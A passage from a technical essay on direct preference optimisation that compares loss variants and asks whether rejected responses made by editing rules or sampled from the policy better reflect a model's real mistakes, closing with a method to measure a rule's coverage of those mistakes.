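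$$\beta\left[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the second logarithm can't fall below $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. When $\beta = 0.1$, making the rejected response less likely adds at most 0.07 to the margin, and any further increase has to come from the chosen response. The margin starts at zero, so a pair whose loss has fallen must have a positive margin. Its chosen response therefore keeps at least half of its original probability, since $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \geq (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$. This is a strict limit for a response of a thousand tokens, but it isn't guaranteed for every pair in a dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

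Cho and colleagues tested the losses on instruction following (IFEval) and on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, but its lead over the runner-up was always less than one point, and each figure comes from a single run. None of these models were trained on edit negatives.

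Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. The penalty depends on $t$, the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. In ordinary DPO, it comes from the function $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. A dataset usually contains only two responses to each prompt, and Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers all responses or only those two. If it covers only those two, and some response outside the data is at least as good, the best policy gives both training responses at most 37% of their original probability.

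They therefore require a function whose minimum is at $t \ge 1$, and they choose $(\log t)^2/2$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, replaces each $\rho$ in DPO with $\rho e^{-\rho}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, lowering only the rejected response's log-probability by 3 nats produces a margin of 6.0, compared with 0.3 in DPO. SquaredPO at first pushes the rejected response down harder than DPO does, but the push has almost vanished once that response has lost 4 nats, while DPO's push still has about 80% of its initial strength. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, it showed less displacement with SquaredPO than with DPO, and its overall performance was competitive. In models that handle images and text, *ACPO* (2026) also kept the chosen response's reward higher, at about +10 compared with +2 for DPO. The margins were similar (about 30 and 27), so a developer who monitors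 only the margin would miss the difference. Neither experiment used edit negatives.

### Tests on edited pairs

Lai and colleagues address this with TD-DPO, a loss that doubles the weight of rejected tokens that differ from the chosen response and halves the weight of those that match it. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of replies without the fault from 86.8% to 92.3%. It also undid the damage from DPO, bringing average length back down to 7.8 tokens and repetition to 0.3%.

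The TD-DPO paper credits the improvement to less interference with the shared text. The arithmetic suggests that the method also contains a mild form of supervised fine-tuning. A shared token counts fully in the chosen response but only half in the rejected one, so before the first edit the two no longer cancel, and a half-strength push towards the shared text remains. This is consistent with the paper's finding that removing the shared tokens from both responses, which eliminates both the interference and this push, worked less well. Training only on the edited tokens may therefore lose some of the improvement. *GAW-PO* (2026) proposes a more selective weighting, based on whether penalising a rejected token would work against the chosen response.

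Fodeh and colleagues give the broadest comparison of losses on edit negatives. Their models extract structured records from patients' messages and from scientific abstracts. They made rejected records by altering correct ones, for example by swapping a label for one the model often confused with it, deleting an entry, adding a false one or changing a link between two entries. Experts supplied 40% of the pairs, based on ambiguities they had met during annotation.

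The table shows how much F1 changed after preference training, averaged over six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. F1 penalizes both missed and spurious items. IPO is a version of DPO with a fixed target margin, and Cal-DPO is designed to keep the chosen response's reward from falling. TAB-PO, which Fodeh and colleagues propose, adds a supervised fine-tuning term only for tokens in the chosen response that the policy currently gives a probability below 0.87.

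| Loss | Patients' messages, three scores | Abstracts, relations | Abstracts, mentions of the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| DPO-Positive | +0.2 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| IPO | −46.8 | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| Cal-DPO | −2.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| TAB-PO | +3.8 | +7.9 | +10.1 |

Plain DPO gained very little from these edits, even though they imitate the model's own errors. DPO-Positive did slightly better on average, which modestly supports using it with edit negatives. Cal-DPO is also designed to keep the chosen response's probability from falling, yet it did worse than DPO on the messages, so a loss's purpose is a poor guide to its results. IPO collapsed on only one of the two datasets, which suggests that its settings didn't suit that dataset.

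TAB-PO's lead is large and consistent, but its results depend heavily on its settings. With the threshold at 0.25 instead of 0.87, a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 61.6 on the main categories in patients' messages, well below the 74.8 it reached with plain DPO. The table also doesn't include DPO with an ordinary fine-tuning term, or further fine-tuning on the correct records alone, so much of TAB-PO's gain could come from extra practice on difficult tokens, with the rejected records contributing little. Using three rejected records per example instead of one raised the Llama's average on the messages by 3.1 points, but each additional pair repeats the correct record, so the model also got three times as much of that practice.

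## Whether the model makes the mistakes the rule invents

Fodeh and colleagues designed their edits to imitate mistakes that their models made, but most rules come from somebody's idea of what could go wrong, and nobody checks whether the policy makes those mistakes. A script may therefore produce thousands of pairs about a mistake that the policy would never make. The main argument for sampling is that it avoids this problem. If a developer samples responses from the policy and keeps the bad ones, the rejected responses contain the policy's own mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them.

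### When the rejected response is already unlikely

Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so a low probability for the whole response is little evidence that the policy rarely makes the mistake. The relevant measure is how likely the policy is to make the mistake at the point where it occurs, given the text before it.

Suppose an edit replaces one token with a wrong one that the policy would have written once in a million times. DPO lowers the wrong token's log-probability by 5 nats, so the policy now writes it about once in 150 million times. With $\beta = 0.1$, this adds 0.5 to the margin and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.47, but the policy's behaviour has changed in at most one case in a million. If the policy had made the mistake 30% of the time, the same 5 nats would have added the same amount to the margin and cut the rate to 0.2%.

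A growing margin can mean that the policy has stopped making a common mistake, or only that a very rare mistake has become even rarer.

The policy may also make a different mistake at the same point. Let $a$ be the right token, $b$ the wrong token the rule produces, and $e$ the wrong token the policy often writes. The table shows how one DPO step changes the policy's raw scores for these tokens, leaving out a common factor.

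| Token | Push from the chosen response | Push from the rejected response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right token, $a$ | $1 - p_a$ | $p_a$ | $+1$ |
| Invented mistake, $b$ | $-p_b$ | $-(1 - p_b)$ | $-1$ |
| Policy's usual mistake, $e$ | $-p_e$ | $p_e$ | $0$ |

The score of the usual mistake, $e$, doesn't change. The right token still gains one unit on it per step, but would gain two if $e$ were the rejected token. The margin grows equally fast in both cases, so by the time the pair's weight has faded, the right token has gained half as much on $e$ as it would have if $e$ were rejected. This calculation assumes training can set each score separately, which it can't, but it shows that an invented mistake can still be useful unless the policy already gets that point right.

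*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) approaches the question from the other end and derives the ideal source of rejected responses. If the chosen responses come from the reference model and the developer wants to reach a policy $\pi^*$, the rejected responses should follow

$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

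With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that ought to become a thousand times rarer should be only about twice as common among the rejected responses as among the reference model's own samples, before normalisation. The ideal rejected responses are thus close to ordinary samples from the model, but with its faults a little more common. This formula is only a rough guide, because we don't know $\pi^*$ in advance and because the formula, like the one for DPO's optimum, doesn't strictly apply to edited copies.

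### Evidence from mathematics in 2024

Two studies from 2024 shaped the discussion, though newer models have long since surpassed the ones they used. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on these, then sampled solutions from the fine-tuned models and used an answer check to find the incorrect ones.

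The first kind of pair contrasted a whole correct solution with a whole incorrect one. DPO on these pairs did no better than supervised fine-tuning, and adjusting $\beta$ didn't fully prevent it from doing worse. Pairing the solutions that differed most in their text helped somewhat. All the incorrect solutions came from the policy itself, so using the policy's own errors was not enough to make DPO beat supervised fine-tuning.

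For the second kind, they located the error in each of eight incorrect solutions per problem. At every step, they sampled continuations to estimate the policy's chance of reaching the right answer within five attempts. They cut the solution off after the first step where this chance was lowest and used the shortened solution as the rejected response. DPO on these pairs matched the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning on about eight times as many synthetic problems, which is the basis of their eight-fold figure.

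The eight-fold figure counts only problems and leaves out the extra computation. If a solution has six steps, sampling five continuations from each step of eight solutions adds 240 samples per problem. Training on the policy's own correct solutions had already given a two-fold gain, which leaves a factor of about four for the incorrect ones. Eight times the data also reduces errors less than it might seem. With supervised fine-tuning, the error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. An eight-fold increase in $D$ would thus lower an error rate of 50% to about 37% on GSM8K or 45% on MATH, which are relative reductions of about 27% and 10%.

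Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) also trained on single steps in *Step-DPO*. They had the policy solve problems, kept the solutions with wrong answers, and used GPT-4 or people to find the first incorrect step. That step became the rejected response, and the correct steps before it became part of the prompt. To get the chosen step, they sampled new continuations from the same point and took the first step of one that reached the right answer.

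In their example, the policy has to find a remainder and writes $-2505 + 12 \times 210 = 30$, when the correct result is 15. This policy makes mistakes when it adds a large multiple to a negative number. A script that alters numbers could have produced the same line, but it doesn't use any information about which mistakes the policy makes, so it might equally have altered a sum that the policy never gets wrong.

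With about 10,000 such pairs, the fine-tuned Qwen2-72B improved from 61.7% to 64.7% on MATH, and the 7-billion-parameter version from 54.8% to 55.8%. The developers also found that chosen steps written by the policy itself worked better than those written by people or GPT-4. They explain that the policy assigns a much lower probability to outside text, and DPO struggles to raise it. The rejected step in this comparison was always the policy's own mistake, so the result is not evidence that real mistakes make better rejected responses than invented ones.

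Single steps don't always work better than whole solutions, either. *CPL* (2024) built both kinds of pair from the same tree search over solutions. On the two tasks most like the training data, single steps scored 37.89 and 69.83, compared with 37.72 and 69.29 for whole solutions. On five other tasks, single steps did better on two and worse on three.

The useful lesson for a developer with a rule is probably about where to put the error. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a later method, Step-Controlled DPO, that introduces errors at steps fixed in advance, with strong reported results on open models. The developer then knows where each error is without searching for it, but the policy may not have trouble at that step.

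### How much the rejected response matters

If DPO learns mainly from the chosen responses, it hardly matters whether the rejected ones contain real mistakes. Pan and colleagues argue for something close to this. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, collected five existing responses to each prompt, and ranked them with a reward model. They varied either the chosen or the rejected response while holding the other fixed. The table gives their results on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs.

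| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

On AlpacaEval, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected one from high to worst added 2.9. On GSM8K, the same two changes added 1.1 and 1.4 points, so the chosen response didn't matter more there. Geng and colleagues started from the same model and found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered much less, perhaps partly because they averaged over 11 benchmarks, most of which don't use a judge to compare conversational answers.

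Another of their experiments held the chosen responses fixed and drew the rejected ones from the current policy throughout training. Pan and colleagues prove that, for small $\beta$, this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a mild penalty for leaving the reference model. The reason is a short calculation. At the first step every pair has the same weight, and the average push from the policy's own samples is

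$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. The pushes against good and bad samples cancel. In the test, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and supervised fine-tuning 35.8.

This result weakens the case for a simple form of sampling, in which the developer takes any response from the policy and labels it rejected without checking it. Sampling provides information about the policy's mistakes only if someone uses an answer key, a test or a judge to find the responses that contain them. Skipping this check can do harm that a well-made edit avoids, because DPO also lowers the probability of any sampled answer that happens to be right, as Yamamoto and Kawahara point out.

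But the same paper also has evidence for sampling. When on-policy rejected responses made up 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval score rose 4.9 points, from 34.5 to 39.4, with the chosen responses' average quality unchanged. That is more than the whole effect of moving the rejected response from high to worst. With poor chosen responses, the gain was only 1.9 points, and raising the share to 20% didn't help further in either case. GSM8K improved by 1.4 points with the better chosen responses, but TruthfulQA fell by 1.9. So the source of a rejected response may matter more than its reward score, which may have little effect.

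In their study of negative learning, Wang and colleagues separated the DPO gradient into the half from the chosen responses and the half from the rejected ones. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, collected the final model's responses to new prompts, and checked at each earlier stage whether each half moved the model towards those responses. On prompts like those in training, the chosen half moved the model towards the final responses, and the rejected half had no clear effect on its direction. On prompts from a different dataset, the rejected half pushed the model away from the final responses at first and towards them later, while the chosen half did the opposite. The rejected responses may therefore matter most for how training carries over to new kinds of prompt, which a test on familiar prompts would not show.

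Neither study used edited responses. Every rejected response in Pan and colleagues' main comparison was a complete answer that a model or person had written in earnest, so even the worst had faults that occur in real writing. They found that one natural response works nearly as well as another as the rejected response, but this doesn't show that a response with a line deleted would work as well.

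### Asking a stronger model for realistic mistakes

A developer who doesn't have the budget to sample can try to make the invented mistakes more plausible. *LiteSearch-VL* (Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra, August 2026) took this approach further than most. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B, two small models that handle images, to answer questions about pictures by searching the web. Running these agents during training to collect their own mistakes would have taken up most of the budget. Instead, the researchers used recordings of a stronger agent, containing about 133,000 decisions, and asked GPT-5 to write bad alternatives to those decisions.

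Each alternative had to belong to one of five failure types:

- answering before finding enough evidence
- using the wrong tool
- using the right tool with a vague query
- repeating an earlier search
- ignoring evidence in the image

GPT-5 had to follow eight rules. It had to write in the small model's voice, as if the action were right, without phrases such as "even though" that would give the mistake away. It could refer only to images that existed, had to follow the tools' required format, and couldn't reveal the correct answer. The action had to fit the requested failure type, so a wrong-tool mistake had to change the tool. The mistake also had to be one that a real small model would make. A program then checked whatever could be checked automatically.

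An audit of a fixed sample found problems in 54% of the records before the researchers added the rules about staying in character and using existing images, and in none afterwards. With the rules, GPT-5 followed instructions much better and produced fewer obvious artefacts, but the audit didn't measure how realistic the records were. GPT-5 saw the picture, the history and the stronger agent's decision, but not what the small models would have done.

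The process gave 324,121 pairs, of which about 234,000 were short enough for training. DPO raised the average score over four benchmarks by 1.0 point for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger, and the 95% intervals before and after overlap widely. The average also gives a benchmark of 59 questions the same weight as two benchmarks of 500. For the larger model, five more correct answers on the small benchmark account for more than the whole gain. The outcomes for all 1,240 questions are less encouraging:

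| Outcome | 2B, before DPO | 2B, after | 4B, before DPO | 4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 232 | 231 | 248 | 254 |
| Partly correct | 106 | 105 | 104 | 112 |
| Wrong subject | 383 | 394 | 298 | 362 |
| No answer | 514 | 505 | 587 | 511 |
| Other | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

After DPO, the larger model left 76 fewer questions unanswered, but it gave 64 more wrong identifications and only six more correct answers. In one case, the model before DPO searched for one plant after another until it ran out of steps, whereas the trained model confidently named the wrong plant.

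Judging by these tallies, the rule may cover the model's actual mistakes poorly. The two most common failures before DPO were giving no answer and naming the wrong subject, and none of the five invented types directly matches either. The match is hard to judge because the types describe single decisions, while the tallies count final results. For example, a repeated search can use up the available steps and leave a question unanswered. Khaki and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is failing to check what they find.

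Their ablations changed the number of tools, the number of steps allowed and the form of supervised fine-tuning. They did not train on one failure type at a time or compare GPT-5's mistakes with mistakes collected from the small models, so we cannot tell whether the small gain reflects unrealistic mistakes, the wrong mix of types or the limits of DPO on such small models. They name real on-policy preferences as the natural next step.

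*A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) used GPT-4o to write "marginally wrong" versions of 130,852 outputs, each with an error type picked at random from twelve. The types include factual inaccuracy and logical flaws, but also grammatical and spelling errors. If every type was equally likely, about 22,000 pairs taught the model to avoid bad grammar or spelling, which few current models need to learn.

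### Edited and sampled responses compared

The fullest direct comparison comes from models that describe images, which often hallucinate things that are not in the picture. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced POVID, in which GPT-4V adds plausible hallucinations to a correct description to make the rejected response. POVID also distorts the image to provoke the model's own hallucinations, so not all of its mistakes are invented. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives POVID's loss, which has a separate weight for each kind of rejected response.

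Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that injected hallucinations do little good because they don't come from the model itself. They compared several methods on the same starting model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column of the table gives the share of responses on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 images, that contain hallucinations.

| Method | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Examples | Hallucination rate |
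|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 34.7% |
| POVID | Correct descriptions | Mainly injected mistakes | 17,000 | 34.3% |
| HALVA | Correct descriptions | Injected mistakes | 21,500 | 32.2% |
| HA-DPO | Model's own, corrected | Model's own | 6,000 | 35.6% |
| RLAIF-V | Model's own | Model's own | 16,000 | 16.2% |
| OPA-DPO | Correct or corrected, after fine-tuning on them | Model's own | 4,800 | 11.6% |

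RLAIF-V more than halved the rate and POVID barely changed it, which favors sampling. But HA-DPO also used the model's own mistakes as rejected responses, and it did slightly worse than no training at all. The methods also differ in their prompts, the number of examples, the judge and sometimes the loss, and RLAIF-V went through several rounds of updates.

Yang, Luo and colleagues' own method, OPA-DPO, provides a cleaner test, but it tests the chosen responses rather than the rejected ones. The model describes an image, and GPT-4V corrects the description with as few changes as possible. Supervised fine-tuning then makes the corrected and reference descriptions more likely under the policy before DPO starts. Without this fine-tuning, the hallucination rate after DPO was 22.6% instead of 11.6%, although the rejected responses were the same. DPO alone hardly changed the model's average log-probability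 for heavily corrected responses. Yang, Luo and colleagues give good evidence that DPO has trouble learning from unfamiliar chosen responses, but much weaker evidence that it can't learn from invented mistakes.

None of these comparisons holds cost equal, and injection wasn't obviously cheaper. POVID used GPT-4V to write the mistakes, while RLAIF-V used an open model, LLaVA-NeXT, as its judge. A fair test would use the same images, prompts, chosen responses and loss, and spend the same amount on each kind of rejected response, so the cheaper kind would get more pairs.

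A possible compromise is to have the policy write the mistakes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) does this over several rounds of training. This should keep the wording close to the policy's own, but the policy might not have made the same mistakes unprompted.

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closest to changing only the rejected responses, in a small experiment that trains models to write book reviews in a given user's style. The rejected response was either another user's real review or one that a language model made up. With DPO, real reviews gave a ROUGE-1 score (a measure of shared words) of 0.360, against 0.332 for made-up ones. With another training method, CoPE, made-up reviews did slightly better, at 0.341 to 0.333. The experiment compares natural and artificial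 text, but it doesn't test the policy's own errors because neither kind of review came from the policy.

For code, there seems to be no direct comparison between rejected programs made by a rule and those sampled from the model. Such a comparison would be useful because a test suite could confirm that both kinds fail, leaving how they were produced as the main difference.

### Measuring how many errors a rule covers

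Without a published comparison for a given task, a developer can check the rule against the policy directly, before making the full dataset:

1. Sample one response to each of about 200 varied prompts, using the fine-tuned model that DPO will start from and the settings it will have in use.
2. Find the errors, with tests or an answer key where possible and by reading otherwise.
3. Sort the errors into types, preferably before looking at the list of edits. Otherwise it is tempting to fit the errors to the rule.
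4. Sort a sample of the rule's edits into the same types.

Let $q_k$ be the share of the policy's errors that belong to type $k$, and $r_k$ the share of the rule's edits. Coverage is the sum of $q_k$ over the types that the rule can produce at all. A second measure, the overlap, also takes the proportions into account:

$$\text{overlap} = \sum_k \min(q_k, r_k)$$

The figures below are invented, for a script that damages smart contracts.

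| Type of error | Policy's errors | Rule's edits |
|---|---|---|
| Missing access check | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong visibility | 5% | 40% |
| Wrong comparison or arithmetic | 35% | 20% |
| Call to a function that doesn't exist | 20% | 0% |
| Requested feature left out | 30% | 0% |

Coverage is 10 + 5 + 35 = 50%, but the overlap is 10 + 5 + 20 = 35%, because most of the edits introduce mistakes that the policy seldom makes. Changing the mix to 20%, 10% and 70% would raise the overlap to 50% without any new code. Raising it further would require a new kind of edit, or sampled responses for the types of mistake that the script can't imitate.

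Generating and judging 200 responses costs $1.60 at the earlier example's price of 0.8 cents each. Most of the work is reading them, which takes about ten hours at three minutes each. If the sample contains 100 errors, an estimate of 50% coverage is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to tell a good rule from a poor one but not to choose between two similar ones.

A script can introduce the same type of error that the policy makes, but in places where the policy wouldn't make it. For example, the policy may often get comparisons wrong in complicated conditions while the script alters simple ones. To check for this, the developer can run the policy over each edited response and record the probability of the first wrong token, given the text before it. For a deletion, that is the first token after the gap. If most of these probabilities are around one in a million,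 the edits are penalising text that the policy wouldn't write, even if the error type matches. Keeping only the most likely edits works best together with a test that confirms that they make the response worse, because a change may be likely under a good policy precisely because it is harmless.

Low coverage also matters less when the rule targets a rare, serious mistake. Suppose the policy leaves out the owner check in 1% of contracts. Sampling would need about 300 contracts for a 95% chance of finding one such case, whereas a script can produce thousands of examples. A 1% mistake is also common enough for DPO to meaningfully reduce its frequency, unlike one the policy makes once in a million contracts.
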